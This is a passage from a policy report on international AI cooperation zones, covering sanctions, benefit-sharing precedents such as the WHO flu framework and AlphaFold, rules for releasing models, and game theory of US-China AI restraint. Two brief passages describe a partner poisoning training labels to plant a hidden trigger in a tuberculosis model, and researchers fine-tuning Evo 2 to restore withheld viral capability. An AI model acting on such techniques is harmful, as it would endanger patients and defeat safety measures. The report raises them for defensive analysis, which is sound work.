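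Expulsion would be more severe, but it would also end the inspectors' right of entry. North Korea threw out the IAEA's inspectors shortly before it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency could no longer monitor the country's reactor. A zone should therefore suspend a cheating member before expelling it, and require it to keep admitting inspectors while suspended. The founding treaty could also require members to keep accounting for shared models and equipment after they leave.

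Publishing the findings is the easiest sanction to impose and the only one that would warn outsiders, such as hospitals about to share data with the same government. But it could also have consequences that the inspectors don't want and can't control. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel, which had been preparing an attack, struck Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran later suspended its cooperation with the agency. A zone's public reports should at least separate what inspectors measured from what they suspect, and leave out patients' details and trade secrets.

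A better chance of detection can deter cheating as effectively as a harsher penalty. In the earlier example of expulsion, if inspectors caught nine cheats out of ten instead of five, the expected loss from cheating would rise from $100 million to $180 million with the same penalty. The founders should also protect patients from the sanctions. A ministry that misused the zone's computers could lose its computing time while its clinics kept the tuberculosis model, because it would already be running on their own machines.

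## Sharing the results

A clinic can keep using the tuberculosis model after its government is suspended only if it has its own copy, so the founders have to decide which results leave the zone and in what form. No published plan for a zone is this detailed, but the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a similar exchange for 15 years, in which countries supply flu viruses and manufacturers owe vaccines and other help in return.

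### What a zone can share

A zone could share seven kinds of result, including a model's weights, which is another name for the parameters that training sets.

| What the zone shares | Who gains most | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Scientists with the equipment to use the methods | A paper on pathogens may teach a harmful technique |
| Data | Developers with plenty of compute | Someone may identify patients; companies may profit and return nothing |
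| Model weights | Anyone with a suitable computer | Users can alter the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Access to a running model | Users with a good connection but little compute | The operator sees what users send and can cut them off |
| Licences | Manufacturers and software companies | Countries outside the licence may pay more or get nothing |
| Products | Patients and clinics | Deliveries stop when the money does |
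| Income | Member governments | Members may want to charge clinics that can't afford it |

Nobody can take back papers, data or model weights after publication. This protects poor countries if their partners change their minds, but it also means that a mistaken release can't be reversed. A zone can, however, stop providing access, products or money. This helps it respond to misuse, but also gives its richest members leverage over clinics that depend on it.

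Weights give a clinic the most independence. An image model is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. But to turn the weights into a medical product, somebody still has to write the program around them, get a regulator's approval, choose the score above which a patient needs a laboratory test, and fix faults. An attacker can also sometimes use the weights to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

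### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

For decades, countries sent flu samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. Late in 2006 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had hit hard, stopped sending samples of that strain. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008), it was reacting to a vaccine that an Australian company had based on a virus Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then couldn't afford the vaccines.

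Indonesian officials later wrote that they had confirmed the company's plan through a journalist and that the plan broke the WHO's own guidance on sharing viruses (CIDRAP, *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*). *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (Fidler, 2007) describes how they looked for a better deal elsewhere, planning to give the samples to a drug company that would develop a vaccine for Indonesia.

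Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets countries control access to their genetic resources. The 2008 paper found the comparison weak, because the convention rewards countries for looking after useful plants and animals, and nobody in Indonesia had cultivated bird flu or wanted to conserve it. The United States argued that international health regulations required countries to share samples, although the regulations mention only "public health information". The countries with the tuberculosis archives would have a stronger claim than Indonesia did, because their hospitals paid to take and label the X-rays.

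In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines, but this did not end the dispute with Indonesia. In May the WHO's members passed a resolution calling for faster sharing of viruses and fairer sharing of benefits. After four years of negotiation, they unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework on 24 May 2011.

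Under the framework, a country sends samples of a flu virus that might cause a pandemic to a laboratory in the WHO network. Under the standard contract for transfers within the network, the laboratories should not seek patents on the samples. A manufacturer outside the network must sign a separate contract with the WHO to get a sample. It may then pass the sample on only to others with a contract, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Disputes that negotiation can't settle go to binding arbitration.

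WHO's contract for outsiders requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
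- license its technology without royalties

The WHO can negotiate either 10 per cent figure down to 5 or up to 20. A company that chose the first two options at 10 per cent and made 400 million doses would donate 40 million and reserve another 40 million. Companies that make only other products, such as diagnostic kits, choose one commitment from a separate list that includes donating kits and strengthening laboratories in developing countries.

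Manufacturers that use the network also help pay for it. Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011), their annual contributions should together cover half of the network's running costs. These costs were about 56.5 million dollars a year at the time, so the manufacturers' share was about 28 million.

*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls the PIP Framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. The framework has raised 350 million dollars and supported 86 countries, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. More than 100 signed contracts have secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, along with antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

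The money companies have already paid is the best evidence that the system works. No one has yet had to supply the promised vaccines, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses in the first year, 11 per cent would be 440 million, enough for 220 million people at two doses each. A government could still block exports from factories on its territory, as some did with Covid-19 vaccines.

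The second contract also has a gap that matters for AI. It covers physical samples, but a laboratory can now build a virus from its published genetic sequence. A company that downloads the sequence may never need a sample, and so may never have to sign the contract.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

The WHO (2025) Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to extend this exchange to other pathogens and to sequences as well as samples. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO. At least 10 per cent would be donations and the rest would be sold at affordable prices, The Peninsula reported. "Affordable" has yet to be defined, but an analysis by the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, includes an Indonesian proposal to set the price at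 the verified cost of production plus a capped margin.

The agreement is not yet in force. Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, governments can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. Negotiators missed the first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 the WHO's members gave them another year.

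*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the competing designs that African countries and the European Union have proposed. Under the African plan, countries or regions would keep the samples and raw data, and companies would have to accept binding terms before getting access. The European plan would connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules, with several ways to get access. Both include binding contracts and an identifier that would follow each sample and the sequences derived from it.

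The main dispute is over how much the contracts should fix in advance. More than 80 states have submitted draft standard contracts. The EU and other rich countries object to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, because this could slow science, burden small companies and lead people to avoid the system. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had promised.

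Influenza itself may fall outside the annex. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September a note in the draft still marked influenza's exclusion for further discussion. In early November there was still no consensus. Pakistan argued that a sequence could be available somewhere without access to it being lawful and traceable, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). On 13 November, governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). Sixty of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

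A zone could get stuck in the same way if it trained a model first and discussed benefits afterwards. The tuberculosis partners should agree on who gets the model, and at what price, before the hospitals open their archives. They could address the European objection by requiring only a short agreement from a student who wants to test a method, but a full contract from anyone who sells a product.

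### What the Protein Data Bank gave away

Structural biologists took the opposite approach and attached no conditions to their data. In 1971 they set up the Protein Data Bank at Brookhaven National Laboratory with seven structures. Working out a protein's structure can take years, and often involves growing crystals of the protein, firing X-rays through them and calculating the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. Journals and funders came to require scientists to deposit their structures, and anyone, including a company, may download them free. The archive now holds more than 200,000 structures. At a commonly cited cost of 100,000 dollars each, repeating the experiments would cost over 20 billion dollars.

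Google DeepMind used these structures to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The company published the model's code and weights in 2021. It also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put predictions online, more than 200 million of them by 2022. Scientists in countries that had never owned the equipment to determine a protein's shape could look up a prediction in seconds.

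The company put more restrictions on the next version, AlphaFold 3, which it described in *Nature* in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, and it too was trained on the public archive. At first scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. After many protested, the company released the code that November and offered the weights to academics on request, again only for non-commercial use. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company, uses the technology to design drugs. In January 2024 it announced deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth 82.5 million dollars up front and nearly 3 billion more if the work succeeds, but the scientists who had deposited the structures had no claim to that money.

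Open data also limited the company's advantage. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same archive to train a comparable model, Boltz-1, and released it for any use, including commercial use, six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Drug companies have kept thousands of their own structures private. In 2025 several of them, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, announced plans to jointly train a model for their own use on some of these structures, through federated learning.

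A contract like the WHO's might have given the depositors a share of the income, or free use of AlphaFold 3. It might also have made scientists slower to deposit data and developers slower to start work, and nobody can know whether AlphaFold 2 would have existed under such terms. Open data are a worse choice for the tuberculosis archive, because patients' X-rays raise privacy concerns that protein structures don't, and because the countries with the X-rays have few companies or laboratories that could copy a foreign product within six months.

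### Three rules for releasing a model

A zone could publish a model's weights for everyone, give vetted users more access than the public, or issue licences that are free only for poorer countries.

Publishing the tuberculosis model would cost little and let clinics use it offline. But a company could then repackage and sell it, and border officials could use it to turn away travellers. The licence could forbid visa screening, but the five governments would have to discover violations and persuade a court, possibly in the offending country, to act. The governments could at least enforce the ban among themselves through the founding treaty.

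Tiered access would give the zone more control. Clinics would send X-rays to the zone's computers, and its staff could close an account that turned out to belong to a visa office. But a 10-megabyte image takes 80 seconds to upload at one megabit a second, and a clinic couldn't use the model when its connection failed. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a model that would be of little help in making a weapon.

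Medicine already uses licences limited to certain countries. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation, negotiates with patent holders so that other manufacturers can supply cheaper versions of their drugs to listed countries. *MPP Signs Multiple Regional Agreements To Expand Access To Flu Antiviral Medicine* (Santos, 2026) reports that the pool has signed agreements with 11 manufacturers for a generic version of baloxavir marboxil, a flu drug. Software is easier to smuggle than pills, but hospitals in rich countries generally need approved medical software, so most would have a reason to pay for the official version.

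The benefit of such a licence would depend on which countries counted as "poorer". India and Indonesia together have more than a third of the world's tuberculosis cases, but the World Bank classes both as middle-income countries, so they would have to pay if the licence were free only for low-income countries. The fees would cover only a small part of the zone's budget. If hospitals in rich countries screened 5 million people a year at 50 cents each, they would pay 2.5 million euros, about 7 per cent of the 35-million-euro budget in the earlier example.

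The best arrangement for the tuberculosis model is probably to publish the weights, ban their use for visa screening, and charge rich countries for an approved and maintained version. The countries that supplied the X-rays should get that version free, whatever their income.

A model that predicts how a virus could escape vaccines needs different treatment. If the zone published its weights, users could remove any safeguards. The makers of the genome model Evo 2 kept human viruses out of its training data, but in 2025 James Black and colleagues restored some of the missing ability by training it further on sequences from 110 human viruses. The altered model was still poor at spotting variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The result shows that leaving data out of training is not a permanent barrier, but it does not show that Evo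 2 is now a useful weapon.

Tiered access is the only one of the three rules that fits this case. Everyone could see the forecasts that vaccine makers need, approved laboratories could query the model, and a few people inside the zone could handle the weights. The zone would also have to limit and log queries, since a user who collected enough answers could train another model to imitate the original. A licence based on national income would not help, because royalties would not deter an attacker and a country's wealth is a bad guide to how safe its laboratories are.

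But tiered access could revive Indonesia's complaint. A country might supply virus samples and then fail the vetting because its laboratory has no biosafety officer. Its contract should therefore guarantee access to forecasts and a share of any vaccine, since it can receive both without holding the model.

### Clinics, electricity and trained staff

A free model is little help to a clinic that can't use it. *Energizing Health* (2023), a report by the WHO, the World Bank and two energy organisations, estimates that nearly a billion people depend on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none. A clinic may also lack X-ray machines, drugs, trained staff, or enough local data to adjust the model to its own patients.

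Google ran into some of these problems in Thailand, where nurses in 11 clinics used its software to check photographs of patients' eyes for damage from diabetes. Emma Beede and colleagues at the company reported in 2020 that the system had rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 per cent, in its first six months. Many clinics had no room dark enough to take good photographs. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes missing a day's work. When the internet failed for two hours at one clinic, nurses screened 100 patients instead of 200.

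In a later study at nine Thai sites, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the model was correct in 94.7 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the specialists who reviewed the images. Because the model was already this accurate, darker rooms and better internet connections would have helped patients more than improving it further.

One reply is that a zone could pay for what the clinics lack. A trial at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, supports this. Peter MacPherson and colleagues, who reported the results in 2021, randomly assigned adults with a cough to ordinary care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray that software scored for tuberculosis. Patients with high scores got a laboratory test. Within 56 days, 15 of 497 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of 473 in ordinary care. The median wait for treatment was one day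 in the X-ray group and 11 days in ordinary care. The numbers are small, and the trial doesn't separate the software's effect from that of the extra tests, although a clinic needs both.

The equipment and tests would cost far more than training the model. Renting a chip for the three and a half hours of the tuberculosis training run might cost 10 dollars. If five countries together screened 100,000 people and the software flagged 10 per cent of them, the laboratory tests alone would cost about 80,000 dollars at 8 dollars each. The countries would also have to pay for X-ray machines, repairs, wages and treatment every year.

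The flu framework is a precedent for spending shared money this way, but its fund is small. Its 350 million dollars average about 4 million for each of the 86 countries it has supported over more than a decade, and some of the money went to global and regional work. Huvos acknowledges that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources. A zone's founders have more room to choose how much to spend this way. If they bought 500 chips instead of 1,000, they would save about 10 million euros a year, enough to pay for more than a million tuberculosis tests.

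## Whether rival governments would take part

The five governments in the tuberculosis project want a tool that detects the disease, and none of them is trying to overtake another. The United States and China might want the same tool, but each would also consider what the other could learn by helping to build it. Their participation matters most for the zone's prohibitions, because a ban on dangerous frontier AI achieves little without the two leading countries.

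### The case for health, climate and farming

Diseases, storms and crop failures cross borders, so one government usually gains when another gets better at predicting them. A model that reads X-rays or forecasts rain also gives an army little it doesn't already have. Supporters of cooperation therefore want rivals to begin with these subjects and take on harder ones later.

Rivals have shared more sensitive technology than these zones would involve, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because an accident on either side could have started a war. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to reduce suspicion, though the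 United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The International Space Station pooled money and skills from several countries, including the United States and Russia. A tuberculosis zone would also be mainly for pooling resources, but the case for it is weaker than for a space station, because the training run costs about 10 dollars and only the patients' data are scarce.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy study, researchers looked systematically for promising fields in 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help sort the texts into themes, reviewed the results by hand, and drew a network connecting each organisation to the themes in its documents. Themes that several organisations shared became candidates for cooperation. In farming, for example, WTO documents describe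 mobile equipment that puts cotton growers in touch with producers in other countries, while OECD documents describe sensors and automated machinery. The resulting list of five fields includes health, the environment and farming.

Agreement of this kind shows that a subject is already on several agendas, so diplomats could start work in existing committees. It doesn't show that any government would pay for a joint project, open its hospitals' archives or give up a use of AI in return, because a ministry can praise AI in healthcare without committing to anything. The OECD and NATO supplied 508 of the documents, or 71 per cent, and China belongs to neither. The United States belongs to all four organisations. The study is therefore much better evidence of what Western governments are willing to discuss than of what China would accept.

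The same researchers later addressed part of this problem in *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), which examined 327 documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. They described the bodies in their first study as a "Western-centric baseline". The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20. All four bodies converged on climate adaptation and education, while farming was mainly an African Union priority and health data mainly an APEC one. The evidence for starting with climate is therefore stronger than for starting with health.

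Agreement on a theme can also obscure disagreement about sharing data. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data to prevent what it calls digital colonialism, while APEC promotes the flow of data across borders to help trade. Turobov and colleagues consider both positions rational responses to different economies, but the positions lead to nearly opposite decisions about whether, for example, a million X-rays may leave a country.

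Health and climate are also politically contentious for some governments. The United States left both the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on climate change in January 2026. An American official might find it harder to defend joining a zone for health and climate than a project on almost any other subject.

### What a rival could gain or damage

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety research. The joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities for everyone, help the rival more than its partner, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. A shared health model raises the same risks, to different degrees.

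The tuberculosis model would add nothing to frontier AI. The software that coordinates its training across dozens of hospitals might be more useful elsewhere, but engineers can already download such software for free. A model of how viruses evolve would be much more concerning.

A partner with less experience would probably learn more from the project, which is why smaller countries would want to join. That could worry an American official if the partner were China. However, work on medical imaging would do little to help a country build a frontier model, and Chinese companies already make good medical software. Shared computers are a greater risk, because a partner might use its time on them for something else. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that members can more easily notice a rival's progress on a system they all use.

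The risk of exposing information is the one most likely to stop a joint health project. Since April 2025, an American rule has restricted transfers of health data on more than 10,000 Americans to China and five other countries, even with names removed. For human genetic data, the threshold is 100 people. The rule exempts some work, including federally funded research, but a hospital's lawyers would have to establish that the exemption applied. China also restricts sending its citizens' genetic material and related data abroad. Federated learning, in which hospitals share model updates instead of patient records, would not remove the legal question, because the updates can leak information from those records.

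A hostile partner could also tamper with the project. It might label as healthy every X-ray that has a certain small mark, so that the finished model would miss tuberculosis whenever the mark appeared. A spy would probably be more interested in the training software, which runs on computers inside every hospital. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find hidden weaknesses in them. The zone could do the same with its training software.

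They judge shared infrastructure harder to cooperate on than verification research or writing common protocols, without ruling it out. Because a zone consists largely of shared infrastructure, two rivals might do better to begin with a common definition of tuberculosis, a common way of testing models and an agreement to publish the scores. Each could then train its own model at home. This would achieve less than pooling the archives, but neither side would need to let the other's software into its hospitals.

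### Two payoff tables

Game theorists describe such choices with payoff tables. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is country A's result and the second is country B's. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better.

Suppose contributing patients' data to a health model costs each of two countries 4. If both contribute, the model is worth 10 to each. If only one does, the model is less accurate and worth 3 to each. The other country still benefits because the contributor publishes the model, which it can then use free.

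| Health model | B contributes | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 6, 6 | −1, 3 |
| A stays out | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Country A does best to contribute if country B does, and to stay out if B stays out. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will contribute. Contributing then gives A an average payoff of 6q − (1 − q), and staying out gives it 3q, so A should contribute if q is above 25 per cent. The countries can remove the small risk of contributing alone by signing a contract under which neither has to contribute until both have committed.

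Country B may also stay out if country A can build an excellent model alone. If that model were worth 9 to each country, B would get 9 by staying out and only 6 by contributing. The members could give B a reason to join by charging outsiders for the approved version.

Restraint in frontier AI has much higher stakes. Suppose two rival governments can each hold back their most powerful models or race ahead. If both race, each faces a higher risk of an accident or a war, and neither gets a lasting lead. If only one holds back, it could be at its rival's mercy.

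| Frontier AI | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | −20, 10 |
| A races | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 10 instead of 6 if B holds back and −5 instead of −20 if B races. B has the same incentives, so both race and get −5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In this model, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

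Racing alone might be less attractive than the table suggests, because the leader could lose control of its own system or a frightened rival could attack before the lead became decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats the danger of such an attack as a reason for the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. If these risks lower the value of racing alone from 10 to 2, A prefers to hold back as long as B does too.

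The game is then a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a race, and that the "stag" is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes. Each side still needs to trust the other. If q is the probability that B holds back, then with these numbers holding back gives A an average of 6q − 20(1 − q), and racing gives it 2q − 5(1 − q). A should hold back only if it is at least 79 per cent (15/19) sure that B will, compared with 25 per cent for the health model.

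Some governments may prefer a race to mutual restraint. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, both sides can have this preference if the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing and the risk of catastrophe is very low. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0, winning 10, losing −6 and a catastrophe −100, and each side has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If p is the chance of a catastrophe, a race is worth 2(1 − p) − 100p on average, which is positive when p is below about 2 per cent. Two governments that both believed the risk was 1 per cent would race even if each fully trusted the other to show restraint.

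### Why success in medicine might not spread

Ten years of successful joint work on tuberculosis would show A that B contributes when doing so is in B's interest. A would learn much less about whether B would give up a chance to lead in frontier AI. If A wrongly trusts B, it ends up 1 point worse off in the health project and 15 points worse off in the frontier race than if it had not trusted B. A can also check whether B's X-rays have arrived, but not whether B is training a model in a secret data centre. A country that cheats in a health project may lose next year's benefits, but the threat of such a loss may not deter a government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate permanently.

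The eradication of smallpox is an uncomfortable precedent for cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union contributed to it while secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign against the disease in 1958 and gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The Soviet Union also expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

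The smallpox eradication campaign was still worth it, because the disease had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But American officials would have been wrong to take Soviet help with vaccines as a sign that the Soviet Union would keep the ban on biological weapons. A government could likewise share its X-rays honestly and still break a promise about frontier AI.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their argument does not depend on trust spreading from medicine. Restraint is rational in a stag hunt if each side expects the other to hold back, but not in a single prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better for each side whatever the other does. The dispute is therefore partly about what the payoffs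 are, and nobody can measure the value of a lead in a technology that does not exist yet.

Inspection could make the conclusion true in more cases. Suppose racing alone is again worth 10, but inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering a secret race early enough for the other side to catch up, which leaves both countries at −5. Cheating on a partner that holds back is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5), or −2 on average, which is worse than the 6 from holding back. The cheated partner's average result also improves, from −20 to −8. For holding back to be the better choice, A now needs to be only about 27 per cent (3/11) sure that B will hold back too, almost as little as in the health project.

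Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) claims that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development, which this calculation requires. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues similarly for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. On this view, each side needs to be confident that the other is constrained, but need not trust its intentions. The 80 per cent figure is the weak point, because the sensors are still at an early stage and a secret data centre would have none.

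Even perfect inspection would not help if one side disliked the terms of the deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. If such a deal were worth −6 to China and an open race −5, China would choose the race even if it knew the United States would keep its promise. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A health zone would add too little to the offer to change China's choice.

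### China's offer

China has done more than any other large country to build an international body for AI cooperation. At home, its government set out an "AI+" programme in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, with international cooperation as a sixth area. The government wants AI agents and devices with built-in AI used across more than 70 per cent of key sectors by 2027. The programme covers health and farming along with nearly every other sector.

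Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he warned of an AI "monopoly" and presented WAICO as a forum where every country would have a seat. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance. AsiaOne reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) that the signatories included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries.

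Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 members and repeats a Chinese estimate that they have nearly half the world's population. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, closer to 40 per cent. The list includes Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

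China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first member to ratify it. The organisation then had 38 founding members, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, and a Chinese spokesman said it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

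WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's tasks include training, joint research, open-source software, and matching countries that need technology with countries that can supply it. It will also promote "AI+" projects suited to each member. A joint tuberculosis model would fit this work easily.

WAICO could run a health project inside a zone, but joining it does not commit a government to any red line. Membership will not impose "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). This makes WAICO easy to join, but it also means that a long list of members shows interest in China's technology and training rather than agreement to restrain AI.

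China gives fairness as its reason, and it has a point, since a few American companies control much of the best AI. China also gains customers for its models and influence over technical standards. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's foreign infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether its members will shape the rules or mostly adopt Chinese ones. Many members have limited technical capacity, which would make Chinese rules hard to refuse.

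Some of the benefits are already on offer. At the Shanghai conference in July, developing countries were offered 5,000 places for specialised AI training, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). In November, China showed AI tools for monitoring emissions, warning of disasters and managing clean energy at the UN climate conference in Türkiye, according to the Global Times' *Chinese AI tools support emissions monitoring and climate resilience* (2026). Both sources are Chinese, and an exhibition is weaker evidence than daily use by a weather office would be.

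### The American position and the talks with China

The US government prefers to spread American AI through trade and alliances. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. It said that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance technology. Besides these stated reasons for distrusting global AI governance, the administration has a strategic one. The United States leads in frontier AI, and a universal agreement would give other governments a say in how it uses that lead. The new chip rule follows from the same concern about helping Chinese companies.

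Some scientific cooperation continues. Researchers in the United States and China work together more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the leading source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement but limited it to basic research. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, so it would be a poor legal basis for a joint AI laboratory, even one for medicine.

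Official talks on AI have been less regular. The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round under President Biden. AI was on the agenda again when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The US government then announced a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

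Both governments have reasons to keep talking. An incident channel could prevent one from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, without requiring either to give up a model, admit inspectors or share patient records. But the talks are about avoiding danger, and a joint health project would be a separate decision. A zone's founders could ask the two governments to use the channel for warnings about shared medical software, which would be useful even if neither joined the zone.

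### Bridgetown and the United Nations

Many smaller governments want both protection from powerful AI and more access to it. The Bridgetown summit in Barbados ended on 23 November 2026 with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI skills and equipment in developing countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, Xinhua reported.

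Guterres told the Security Council the next day that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua. He argued that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, and that most states have had little say in technologies that will shape their futures.

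The proposed regional pools of chips would provide access, and the framework could contain prohibitions. Together they are the closest the UN has come to the two parts of a zone. If they stay separate, a government can take the chips and ignore the framework. But combining them would impose conditions on the poorest countries that the United States and China could avoid, because they have plenty of chips.

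### The zone in Baoting

China has a project whose name closely matches the idea of a cooperation zone, the China-Europe (Baoting) Green Digital Innovation Cooperation Zone, in a county in the south of the island of Hainan. Xinhua's *中欧（保亭）绿色数字创新合作区建设有序推进* (2026) describes it as a landmark project in Hainan's efforts to become a national model for environmental policy. The zone is meant to attract low-carbon industries and develop a green digital economy.

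So far the zone is only a building site. In early June 2026 workers were building the main road of its Ningyuan district and a tunnel for pipes and cables beside it. At the Jiamao medical and health park they were working on the walls and interiors. Xinhua published photographs of both places, so the reports of construction are credible.

There is less evidence of European participation. Xinhua named no European government, company, university or hospital as a partner, and did not mention AI. People's Daily Online's *Construction of green digital innovation cooperation zone underway in Baoting* (2026) is an English version of the same Xinhua report, so it adds no independent confirmation. The claims about the zone's aims, importance and European character all come from Chinese state media, and there is no known independent account. There is also no known treaty, joint budget or list of prohibitions.

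On this evidence, Baoting is a Chinese development zone that is international only in name. That could change if a European hospital agreed to do research there, or if a European government gained a vote on what happens there. SESAME, the laboratory in Jordan, had identifiable member states before it produced any results.

In the Boao Lecheng medical zone on Hainan's east coast, which the Chinese government approved in 2013, hospitals can use some foreign drugs and devices that regulators have not yet approved for the rest of China. This shows that special rules for one place can speed up medical work. But it is a national zone, so it does not show how rival governments would share control.

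### One zone, two zones or a smaller one

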